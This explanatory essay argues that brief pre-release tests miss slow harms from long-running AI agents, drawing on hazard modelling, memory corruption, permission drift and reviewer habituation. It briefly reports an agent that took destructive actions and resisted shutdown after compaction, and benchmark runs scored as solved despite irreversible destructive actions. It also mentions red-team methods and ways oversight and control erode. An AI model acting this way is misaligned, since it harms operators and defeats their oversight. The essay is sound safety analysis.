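# Short pre-deployment tests and the slow harms of long-running AI agents

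## Short tests and long-running agents

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out with tools to reach a goal someone has set. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent opens a file, runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command, continuing until it reaches the goal or something stops it. Developers mostly test agents for minutes or hours at a time, but customers may then leave the same agents running for days, weeks or indefinitely. Some harms may arise, or become visible, only over that longer period.

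AI agents have been running for longer. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic claimed by late 2025 that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models whose actions may unfold over days or weeks.

### Agents, harnesses and episodes

A language model on its own produces text. The harness, which some people call the scaffold, is the software that turns that text into action. It runs the loop, calls the tools, stores memory and retries when something fails. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, reports that the length of task an agent can finish is often limited more by the harness than by the model. So a test result applies to a model in a particular harness, and a customer who puts the same model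 into a different one may have an agent that nobody tested.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a small company has an agent that maintains the outside software libraries its website depends on. Once an hour, the harness starts the model, which first reads a file of notes from its earlier runs. The model then checks for new library versions, tests one, installs it if the website still works, and adds a line to the file about what it did.

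An episode is one attempt at a task, from a defined start to success, failure or time-out. Chen and colleagues define a session as a continuous stretch of interaction between the agent and a user or calling program. In the example, each hourly wake-up is a session, and an upgrade that the agent begins at three o'clock and finishes at five is one episode spread over three sessions. The whole job is not an episode, because it has no end and nobody will mark it as passed or failed. Run length is the time the agent operates without anyone resetting its state. In the example, the run starts on the day the company installed the agent, because the notes file has survived every wake-up since.

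Testers usually evaluate agents in episodes. They would give this agent one outdated library, a copy of the website and a time limit, check whether the site still works afterwards, then wipe everything and start again.

### How developers test agents before release

Much of this testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, while workplace tasks are connected to other tasks and change as people work on them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has listed ways in which its original tasks differ from real work, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and few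 tasks penalize mistakes. The last difference matters most for slow harms, because a slow harm is often a mistake whose penalty comes later.

Red-teaming means trying to provoke bad behaviour. A red team might hide a malicious instruction in a web page that the agent will read, or ask the agent in 50 different ways for help with a crime. Evaluators mix the two approaches. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and information from the companies about how they use agents internally.

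Outside evaluators usually get access to models late and for only a short time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that have been disclosed. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the figures call for some caution. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, seven with GPT-4.5 and three weeks with GPT-5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it had in mind would have taken too long to develop. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. AISI could not insist on that much time because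 it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

An access period is also much longer than any single run within it. Evaluators spend the time setting up tests, running many separate episodes, often in parallel, and writing up the results. The relevant measure for slow harms is the evaluation window, the longest continuous stretch of behaviour that a test observes, including any follow-up of its effects. In most benchmarks, this window lasts minutes or hours.

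Some windows now reach a day or two. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted weakness, where the agents had to find their own way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports median run lengths of 15.4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for the older GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Twelve attempts of about 15 hours make very roughly 180 agent-hours (operating time summed over all copies of an agent), but the window is still the length of one run.

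Some outside audits last far longer than this, but they study something else. According to 80,000 Hours, METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 going through Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Nobody followed a single agent over that time to see how it behaved.

### Four measures of length

"Long-running" can mean at least four things, and these can differ widely for the same agent. Suppose each wake-up of the library agent takes two minutes and 15 steps (single actions, such as running a command), and a human engineer would need ten minutes for the same check. After 90 days, the four measures are as follows.

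| Measure | What it counts | The library agent after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of running | Time in which the model and its tools are at work | 72 hours |
| Number of steps | Single actions | 32,400 |
| Human working time | Time a skilled person would need for the same work | 360 hours, or nine 40-hour weeks |
| Calendar time in deployment | Time since the agent started the job | 2,160 hours |

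This agent has done three days, nine weeks or three months of work, depending on the measure. A benchmark episode built from a single check would take the agent two minutes and 15 steps, or a human ten minutes.

The number of hours an agent runs also has no fixed ratio to human working time, the time a human expert would need for the same task, because faster models finish sooner. GPT-6 Astra needed nearly three times as many hours as GPT-6.2 Astra to break into the same network, though the human working time was the same for both.

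People most often mistake human working time for another measure, because METR's best-known chart uses it. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Lee gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, which does not mean that the model ran for 12 hours or that anyone watched it for that long. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review said that people often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complex. Similar terms add to the confusion, since Chen and colleagues use "horizon" to mean the number of steps a task requires.

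The same survey distinguishes three other terms that people use almost interchangeably. A long task is one that requires many steps. Long context is a property of the model, and means that it can take in a lot of text at one time. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session is still available at a later one. Each can occur without the others. An agent can do a long task with a short context if the harness keeps summarising earlier steps, though the summaries may leave out something important. The library agent does only short checks, but it has long-term memory because its notes file goes back three months.

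A developer who tests an agent on longer and longer tasks, but starts each one with an empty notes file, will learn a good deal about how well the agent handles long tasks. The developer will miss any effect that three months of the agent's own notes would have on its behaviour.

### The argument

The case for worrying about short tests can be put in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Tests before release observe short stretches of an agent's behaviour.
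2. Some harms need accumulated time or accumulated state. They cannot occur in a short stretch, or nobody could see them there.
3. Good results over short stretches do not extrapolate to those harms.
4. No substitute that is available before release closes the gap.

Conclusion: anyone who wants to find such harms has to look for them after release.

"State" here means anything an earlier action leaves behind that can affect a later one, including the agent's notes, the files it has changed, the software it has installed, and the habits of the people who work with it. "Release" means the start of real work, whether for customers or inside the company that built the agent.

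The argument fails without premise 3, even though that premise may look like a repetition of premise 2. Suppose the library agent leaves one temporary file behind at every wake-up. After 90 days there are 2,160 of them, and eventually the disk fills and the website goes down. This harm takes months to appear, but a tester who watched two wake-ups could have predicted it from the rate at which files accumulate. Slow harms are a problem for short tests only when the tester knows no rule for predicting them from the agent's early behaviour.

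Short tests are still useful for finding problems that appear quickly, and people who monitor agents after release may still miss the slow harms they are looking for.

### Where the argument comes from

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) raised this worry before the present generation of agents, when AutoGPT, a program that strung together calls to GPT-4, was new. It named four characteristics that make a system more of an agent: its operator specifies the goal but not the method, its actions affect the world with no human in between, it behaves as if it pursues a measurable objective, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long time. The harms it expected from such systems included delayed ones, whose cause has no immediate impact, and systemic ones, which pervade a society. Low-stakes decisions can produce both,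 since each may look inconsequential even when together they do damage. The paper's example was a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed to higher rents across the United States.

That modestly supports premise 2, because Chan and colleagues ran no agents and reasoned from older systems such as social media feeds. They also granted that the evidence is mixed for many of the harms people attribute to social media.

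Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that most safety evaluations score single responses to single prompts, and that those covering several turns of conversation often assume a user with bad intentions. In their example, a student talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, but the student's decisions and emotional dependence gradually shift. They describe three ways such harm can arise: small biases that compound with repeated exposure, attachments that form over a sustained relationship, and model behaviour that appears only after several turns.

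These routes need very different amounts of time. A tester can catch behaviour that appears on the fifth turn by holding a longer conversation, which takes an afternoon at most. Only the compounding and the attachment need weeks or months. In the student's case, the harm builds up in a person. An agent that maintains software libraries at night works with nobody who could become attached to it, so any harm that builds up must be in files, notes and settings.

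By 2026 developers were making a version of the argument themselves. OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations missed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* called for periodic outside assessment of the risks from developers' internal use of AI, which is roughly what the conclusion recommends.

### Disputes over the premises

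All four premises are open to dispute. The premise that tests observe short stretches describes current practice, which can change, and it is already out of date if "short" means an hour. Money is hardly the obstacle, at least for tests like Zero Energy, where a median run cost $168 with the newer model and $429 with the older one. Time is a harder constraint, because a 90-day trial does not fit into a three-week access period. Longer access may be coming. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has signed agreements that will let four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, follow its models and safeguards over longer periods. For now, the premise still holds on a scale of weeks and months. Even a long test can also leave out much of an agent's working environment. The Zero Energy network, for example, had no real users and no security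 staff who might have responded to the intrusion.

A sceptic about premise 2 would say that a longer deployment merely gives the agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose the library agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of deleting the customer database each time it wakes up. Over 2,160 wake-ups, the chance of losing the database is about 19%, but a developer could find this danger just as well by waking 2,160 fresh copies once each. OpenAI's own summary, that persistence gives models more opportunities for unwanted actions, fits this reading. But an agent might also write something false into its notes in week two and rely on it in week ten. No number of fresh copies woken once each would reveal this failure, because it depends on what the agent wrote earlier in the same deployment. How much of the danger is of this second kind is an empirical question, and the whole argument depends on the answer.

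Ibrahim and colleagues, who otherwise support the argument, make a concession that counts against premise 3. They write that once experiments with people have established which model behaviours lead to which harms, testers can turn those behaviours into quick static tests. If that works, someone has to do the slow study only once, and a short test is enough afterwards. The short test would have to keep working for new models and new uses, and it would not help with harms that nobody has studied yet.

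Engineers are most likely to attack Premise 4, and they can use the four measures of length to see where. The library agent spends 90 days in deployment but runs for only 72 hours. A simulator that skipped the waiting could take it through the whole period in three days, well within the time METR had with GPT-5. The simulator would need three months of plausible new library versions and plausible reactions from the engineers who work alongside the agent. The library versions could come from old records, but the engineers' reactions are harder to simulate. Ibrahim and colleagues see promise in simulated users, especially for studies that would be unethical with real people, but warn that such simulations are still limited in believability, accuracy and diversity.

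## The ways a harm can depend on time

Premise 2 is that some harms need accumulated time or state. Time can matter for at least five reasons, and each requires a different kind of test. The harm may be a rare event with a constant hazard rate, or the hazard rate may rise during the run. The harm may also be cumulative, begin only when something crosses a threshold, or be latent.

Harms can also be sorted by how long they take to arise. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) sorts emotional harms from language models into three tiers by time, including one for harm that arises only after prolonged exposure. But a tester who knows only that a harm is slow doesn't know whether testing a thousand fresh copies of the system would reveal it as well as a long wait would.

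### A rare event with a constant hazard

The hazard rate is the chance of a harmful event in the next short interval, given that none has happened so far. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, compares it to a car's speedometer, because it gives the rate at one instant and may change in the next. If the hazard rate stays the same, the probability that the event happens at least once by time T is

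P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

Here h is the hazard rate per hour and T is the number of hours. The term exp(−hT), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −hT, is the chance that the event does not happen during those T hours.

The library agent wakes up every two minutes and has a one-in-10,000 chance of deleting the customer database each time, so h is about 0.003 per hour of running. Over 72 hours, hT is 0.216 and P(T) is the 19% given earlier. The agent is equally dangerous in every hour. An agent might have a hazard like this if the harm happens by chance, for example if the model picks its words partly at random and rarely picks a disastrous command.

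Many short runs are the right test for such an event, because only the total exposure matters. NIST notes that, under this model, one tool operating for 1,000 hours is equivalent to ten tools operating for 100 hours each. The tester still has to work out how many hours without the event are enough.

### A hazard that rises with run length

Now suppose the agent's mistakes persist. For example, it writes a wrong note or leaves an edit half finished, and later works from it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contains a small model of this process. At each step, a run without an error picks one up with probability q, and a run with an error recovers with probability r or fails with probability b.

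The paper plots this model with q at 3% and b at 5%. If the agent never recovers and an error needs at least one step to do damage, a fresh run cannot fail at its first step. The chance of failing at the next step then rises to about 1.1% after ten steps and about 2.8% after a hundred, and levels off at 3%. Recovery lowers that limit, and the paper concludes that long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent notices and repairs its errors.

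The same paper cites some data consistent with this. When SWE-agent, an early coding agent, used GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks also produce more failed edits, so task difficulty may explain part of the drop.

Engineers often describe a changing hazard with the Weibull distribution:

P(T) = 1 − exp(−(T/s)^k)

T is again the length of the run in hours. The scale s, also in hours, is the run length by which about 63% of runs have had the event. The hazard rises during the run if the shape k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. At k = 1 the formula reduces to the constant case, with h = 1/s.

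With k = 2 and s = 500 hours, the hazard is proportional to how long the agent has been running. It rises from 0.0008% per hour at hour 1 to 0.8% per hour at hour 1,000.

### When short runs can replace a long one

A developer with 1,000 agent-hours can do a thousand one-hour runs or a single 1,000-hour run. For a one-hour run, (T/s)^k is (1/500)², or 0.000004. A thousand independent runs bring the total to 0.004, so the chance of seeing the event at least once is 1 − exp(−0.004), about 0.4%. For the 1,000-hour run, (T/s)^k is (1,000/500)², or 4, so the chance is 1 − exp(−4), about 98%.

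The table compares this agent with one that has a constant hazard of 1/500 per hour.

| How the developer spends 1,000 agent-hours | Chance of seeing the event, constant hazard | Chance of seeing the event, rising hazard (k = 2, s = 500 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of 1 hour | 86% | 0.4% |
| 100 runs of 10 hours | 86% | 4% |
| 10 runs of 100 hours | 86% | 33% |
| 2 runs of 500 hours | 86% | 86% |
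| 1 run of 1,000 hours | 86% | 98% |

Many short runs can replace one long run only if the hazard does not depend on how long the run has lasted or on what state has built up. Otherwise, adding up agent-hours gives the wrong answer, which can be too high as well as too low. Short runs exaggerate the danger of a long one when the hazard falls over time. Many manufactured products have a falling hazard in their first weeks because the defective ones break early, and a badly configured agent might likewise fail on its first day or not at all.

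The hazard can change over time even when the model's weights are frozen. *Artificial Id* (2026) points out that a persistent agent with a fixed model can still accumulate memory and change the environment that supplies its later inputs. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for running populations of agents over long periods, goes further, claiming that short observation alone can't close the gap between bounded tests and real operation. This is too strong as a general rule, because it is wrong for a rare event with a constant hazard and may be wrong for a hazard that depends only on state. In the second case, a tester could copy a three-month-old notes file into a fresh agent and start the short runs from there.

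### How to find a rising hazard

A tester needs runs of different lengths to find out whether the hazard rises over time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that future benchmarks vary the length of the task and report how performance degrades. It also suggests measuring the time until an agent first breaks a rule.

Many runs will end before the event being studied occurs. Statisticians call these runs right-censored, meaning that the event, if it ever happens, happens after observation stops. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies right-censoring to its 20-step episodes, so an agent that reaches step 20 without the event counts as having lasted at least that long, rather than as being safe.

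Pooling tasks with different hazards can make the hazard seem to fall over time even when it does not change in any single task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a constant hazard of 10% per hour and the other half 0.1%. The average hazard starts at about 5% per hour. After 50 hours, nearly all the high-hazard tasks have failed, and the average among the remaining tasks is below 0.2% per hour.

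Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, studies the curves that plot an agent's success against the length of a task. Zhao proves that, under a standard model of how tasks differ, a curve of the usual shape can never rule out a hazard that rises within every task, however precisely the curve is measured. Repeated runs of each task help, but only under further assumptions. Zhao would prefer to run the same task many times at each of several lengths, for example by cutting off one long task at different points.

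Even then, the tester has to see failures. NIST advises that estimates of the Weibull shape are usually reasonable with at least ten exact failure times and often very inaccurate with fewer than five. There is also no strong reason to expect an agent's hazard to follow a Weibull curve, and the value k = 2 is only an illustration. According to *The Horizon Gap*, the survey of papers on long tasks, no general, empirically validated theory yet explains how agents degrade over long runs. In some of the findings it covers, runs either stay coherent or lose coherence badly, with few cases in between.

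### Cumulative harm

Cumulative harm builds up from many effects that are each too small to count as a failure, so it doesn't happen at any one moment. Suppose every library upgrade makes the company's website two milliseconds slower. The test counts an upgrade as a success if the site still works, so every upgrade passes. After 500 upgrades, each page takes a second longer to load, and customers begin to leave. A hazard rate describes this kind of harm badly because it measures the chance of an event, not the total size of the harm.

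*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of interactions between people and AI. Repetition is much the easiest of these to test for. Someone who timed the page before and after ten upgrades could find the two-millisecond slowdown and multiply it to estimate the long-term effect. The short test fails in this example only because it records pass or fail and not the small slowdown.

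Multiplying the harm seen in a short test by the length of the deployment doesn't give a reliable estimate when effects reinforce one another. For example, if customers who leave a slow site also stop reporting its faults, the agent has less information and its later upgrades may get worse. A test for that kind of harm has to include this feedback loop, which requires a longer trial or a simulation with believable customers.

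Cumulative harm can also come from many short runs. A thousand copies of an agent, each working for one hour and then wiped, can do as much damage to a shared market as one copy working for a thousand hours, because the damage builds up outside the agents.

### Harm that begins at a threshold

The library agent's temporary files are a different case because they do no harm until they fill the disk.

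Language models cross a threshold when a run outgrows their context. The harness then replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. If the engineer wrote on the first day that the agent must never touch the payment system, and the summary leaves that line out, the agent keeps working without the rule. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats this as an important risk that can arise without an attacker. It cites a real incident in which an agent carried out destructive actions and resisted shutdown after compaction had discarded what the user had told it.

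The Weibull formula can represent such a case by adding a waiting time, µ, before which the event cannot happen, and replacing T with T − µ. If µ is 200 hours, even a million runs of 199 hours will not produce the event.

A tester who knows which quantity matters can push it to the threshold by starting the agent on a nearly full disk or giving it enough text to force a compaction. The same taxonomy cites a study in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30–70% once the context passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A tester can load that much text quickly. Thresholds that nobody has thought of are harder to test for, and the most direct way to find them is a long run under realistic conditions.

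### Latent harm and two kinds of delay

A latent harm is caused early in a run but becomes visible only later. Toxicologists similarly use "latency" for the time between an exposure and the disease. For agents, it helps to distinguish the delay in occurrence, which is the time between the agent's action and the harm, from the delay in detection, which is the time between the harm and someone noticing it.

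Suppose the library agent does something harmful in its first minute and the company finds out four months later. If the agent published the customer database on an open web page and strangers downloaded it within the hour, the harm occurred almost at once and only its detection was delayed. A short test could have caught this by checking what the agent had made public. If the agent instead switched off the nightly backup, the harm itself is delayed, because nobody loses any data until the main disk breaks in month four. A tester could still find the disabled backup on the first day, but would have to recognise it as dangerous before it had caused any harm.

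Ordinary scoring often misses both. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined agents doing software engineering and computer tasks, and found that 83.5% of the failed runs ended on a step that looked correct. It also found between 3 and 14 runs that were counted as solved even though the agent had taken an irreversible, destructive action. These actions happened during the evaluation, so examining the same runs more closely would have been more useful than running a longer test.

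Harms can take a long time to detect. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In each incident, the system failed for a time while every automated check reported no problems. These periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, a backup to an external drive failed because the operating system denied the job access. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the agent system recorded as normal.

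A person reading the agent's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, and Wu reports that noticing them took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them. A long observation period can therefore miss a harm if nobody checks the right thing. Wu built and ran this one system and included only silent failures, so the figures don't show how common such failures are.

### Cases that are hard to place

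If a harness restarts an agent every midnight, the model's context is cleared, but the notes, settings and installed software stay as the agent left them. NIST observes that a repair may leave a machine as good as new, better or worse, and the same is true of a restart.

The difference can be large. Suppose an agent works around the clock for 30 days with the rising hazard from the table. If the danger builds up only in the context, the month counts as thirty separate 24-hour runs, and the chance of the event is about 7%. If the danger builds up only in the files, the month counts as one 720-hour run, and the chance is about 87%.

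Harm could plausibly build up in an agent's files. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) studies how ordinary conversations, with no attacker involved, can gradually corrupt the memory and instruction files that a personal agent loads in every session. A tester could find out where the harm builds up by running two groups of agents for a month, wiping only the context in one group and both the context and the files in the other.

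Or suppose the library agent installs a security certificate that is valid for 90 days and arranges no renewal. The website works until day 90, when browsers start to reject it. The harm is latent, since its cause was a single action on the first day, but it also begins at a threshold. That threshold depends only on the date, not on how long the agent has run or how many steps it has taken. A simulator that took the agent through three months of work in three days would miss this failure unless someone also moved the computer's clock forward.

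## How small actions accumulate in an agent's surroundings

An agent can become more dangerous over three months even if it behaves the same way every day, because the files it edits, the access it holds and how closely engineers check its work can all change. Its behaviour may also change during a long run, but none of the mechanisms described here depends on that.

### Errors that stay put and errors that breed

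The numbers in this example are invented. An agent maintains a company's supplier records and makes one error every five days that automated checks don't detect. If these errors are independent and nobody fixes them, the records contain 18 of them after 90 days.

Now suppose the agent also works from these records. It copies a wrong bank code into a new supplier's entry, or calculates a discount from a wrong price, so the existing errors produce new ones at a rate of 3% a day. The expected number of errors after t days is then

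E(t) = (a/g)(exp(gt) − 1)

Here a is the 0.2 fresh errors a day and g is the breeding rate, 0.03.

| | After 1 day | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors stay independent | 0.200 | 6 | 18 |
| Errors also breed at 3% a day | 0.203 | 10 | 93 |

A tester cannot distinguish the two cases with a one-day test that starts with clean records, because the expected difference between them is 0.003 errors. Even a tester who knew the exact rate of fresh errors would need more than 80,000 such tests for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

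Planting 100 errors in the records in the morning would be much quicker. If existing errors lead to new ones, about three new errors should appear by the next day on top of the usual 0.2. However, the tester would have to plant the kinds of error the agent really makes, and then recognise the new errors that result from them.

### Silent errors in records

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how errors build up in documents. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and asked for pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense category and then merge the files again. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content counts as damage. Each edit was a separate session, so damage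 could carry over only through the document.

After 20 edits, the three frontier models in the test (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the content. Scores after the first two edits predicted later scores poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits, but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. The models preserved Python code far better than most other kinds of document, and 17 of the 19 preserved it almost perfectly.

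Errors clearly persist in this experiment, but the average scores show no sign that they lead to further errors. If Claude Opus 4.6 had lost the same share of the document in every pair of edits as in the first, 55% would have remained after 20 edits, but 73% did. When the researchers extended some runs to 100 edits, the losses continued but slowed. The average could still hide errors leading to further errors in some documents, because the most fragile ones deteriorate much of the way early on.

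About 80% of the damage came from a few severe failures, each causing a loss of at least ten percentage points in a single pair of edits. Someone who compared the document before and after each edit would have a fair chance of noticing losses of that size. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, where software checks each step's result before the next step begins, but it gives no figures for how much this helps. Checking is harder in ordinary work, where most edits are meant to change the document and nobody has a correct version to compare it with.

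### Agent-written code as the standard for the next change

An agent that writes software often also writes the tests for it, so its misjudgements can end up in the checks that are supposed to catch them. Suppose the library agent writes a test that allows a page five seconds to load. A later upgrade that slows the page to four seconds will pass, and the engineer reviewing it will see that all the tests succeeded.

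*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) describes this process in its analysis of coding agents inside AI companies. The team, which includes researchers from the University of Oxford and the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, applied three hazard analysis methods from systems safety. They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis to look for gaps in published safety plans, such as a duty with no named owner, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for ways a control could fail, such as a stop order that reaches an agent too late.

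The researchers based their account of slow change on the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which is used to find danger that arises when every part works acceptably. They divided the work into six functions. Developers request and submit changes, the agent writes the code, reviewers and automated checks accept or reject it, and a monitor examines the agent's sessions afterwards. In the background, one group provides the computing infrastructure and another sets the policies. They traced how the output of each function affects the others, then asked what would happen if several functions drifted towards the edge of what is acceptable at the same time.

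In a pattern called codebase saturation, an agent writes code, the company merges it, and the agent reads the merged code as context for its next task. Over months, the tests, the documentation and the reviewers' idea of normal code increasingly reflect the agent's judgement, including any consistent bias. People could interrupt this loop by writing some tests from the requirements, without looking at the agent's code.

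This feedback loop is so far only a hypothesis. Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic company from public documents, without operational data, and state that they have not confirmed that the patterns occur in practice. They also used a language model to suggest candidate patterns, and expect that other analysts would have produced a somewhat different set.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,600 commits (saved changes to code) labelled as the work of one of five AI coding assistants. They ran automated checks on the code before and after each commit and found 484,366 new issues. About 89% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, so security issues accumulated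 while code smells did not.

None of this tests whether old defects lead agents to write new ones. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites studies in which models repeatedly refined code and introduced defects that correctness tests missed. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. But *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (September 2026) still called the long-term effect of coding agents on software quality "largely unexplored".

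### Access that nobody withdraws

Suppose an engineer lets the library agent edit the payment system in week two so that it can finish one difficult upgrade. The upgrade works, and nobody withdraws the permission. In week ten the agent makes a kind of mistake it has always made, but this time the mistake stops customers from paying. In a test where the agent had only its original permissions, the same mistake would have done no harm.

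Carlucci and colleagues include such exceptions in a wider pattern of drift over weeks and months. Permission exceptions pile up, someone removes monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but the same pressures of productivity, tiredness with false alarms and growing trust push them all towards looser control. Safeguards meant to back one another up can therefore weaken together. Wider use of agents speeds this up because the same reviewers then have more changes to check.

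An expiry date on every permission exception would stop much of this, if someone were responsible for enforcing it. In the companies' published frameworks, the researchers found nobody named as responsible for updating access policies. They also found a named role with the authority to expand an agent's deployment, but none with the authority to cut it back. The companies may have such people without saying so. The researchers suggest that auditors ask for the number and age of permission exceptions, which would make the buildup measurable.

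*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) provides a little evidence about how users react when an agent does something wrong. It asked people how they would prevent a repeat, and their answers included tighter permissions, better instructions and checking by hand. People who had experienced a failure were less likely to propose conceptual fixes, such as changing permissions, than people who had only imagined one. This is a reason not to assume that a bad experience will lead users to remove exceptions, though it doesn't show that exceptions accumulate.

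### False entries in long-term memory

A false note that an agent later relies on may be the agent's own mistake, or an attacker who can write to its long-term memory may have planted it.

*MemDoctor* (2026) reports an experiment that altered correct values in an agent's memory and tracked their effect on its answers. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the altered values were still in memory. The alterations raised the failure rate 43 percentage points above that of an untouched control, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but only 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. Keeping the original documents alongside the agent's notes therefore looks like a useful safeguard.

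The system also recovered the correct answer in 62% of the cases with a planted failure when it received feedback on whether its answers were right, but nobody provides that feedback when an error is silent.

An error in an agent's memory propagates only if it causes the agent to store a new error. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports this in AgentDriver, a driving agent that plans a vehicle's path by looking up similar cases in its memory. A faulty plan from memory can lead to another faulty plan, which the agent then stores. The agent did worse from the start than a version that retrieved only correct plans.

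Deleting a false entry from an agent's memory may not be enough, because the agent can derive it again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent infers a wrong rule from experience, acts on it, records what it did, and later infers the same rule from that record. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 41.6% of the time with a memory of past attempts, but only 33.3% of the time when it also kept the rules it had inferred from them. Success rose to 54.7% when the system chose how to use past attempts for each task and discarded any inferred guidance afterward. Stored rules can also help, as they did for another model, Gemma 4, on a benchmark of science tasks. The evidence for the loop itself consists of associations between earlier and later rules over ten rounds of memory updates, which is weaker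 evidence than an experiment that planted a rule and tested whether it returned.

### Errors passed between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports a test of six frameworks for running groups of agents that planted one error in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error, even in some where one agent was assigned to review the others' work. The test was harsh, because agents have little reason to doubt their own instructions. The paper's model of how errors spread has a threshold much like an epidemic's. When agents correct one another too weakly, a single error can spread rapidly through the group.

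Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much individual agents amplify, weaken or correct the errors they receive. The researchers used these measurements to predict how badly an error would affect the group's final answer. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method.

This is evidence against premise 3, at least for this mechanism, because the researchers used short measurements of its parts to predict how far an error would travel. But their workflows dealt with knowledge and reasoning questions and ended with an answer. If agents also write to shared files, an error can outlast the conversation in which it spread and reach agents that start work weeks later. A reviewing agent has a better chance of stopping the error if it checks the original source than if it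 reads only other agents' messages.

### People who check less

Reviewers' trust in the agent builds up because the less they check, the fewer errors they find. The agent then looks more reliable, which gives them even less reason to check.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The reviews spanned seven months and came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

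The researchers think habit under a growing workload is the best explanation, but they could not measure the quality of the code. The agents received updates during the study, so reviewers may have approved more because the code was better.

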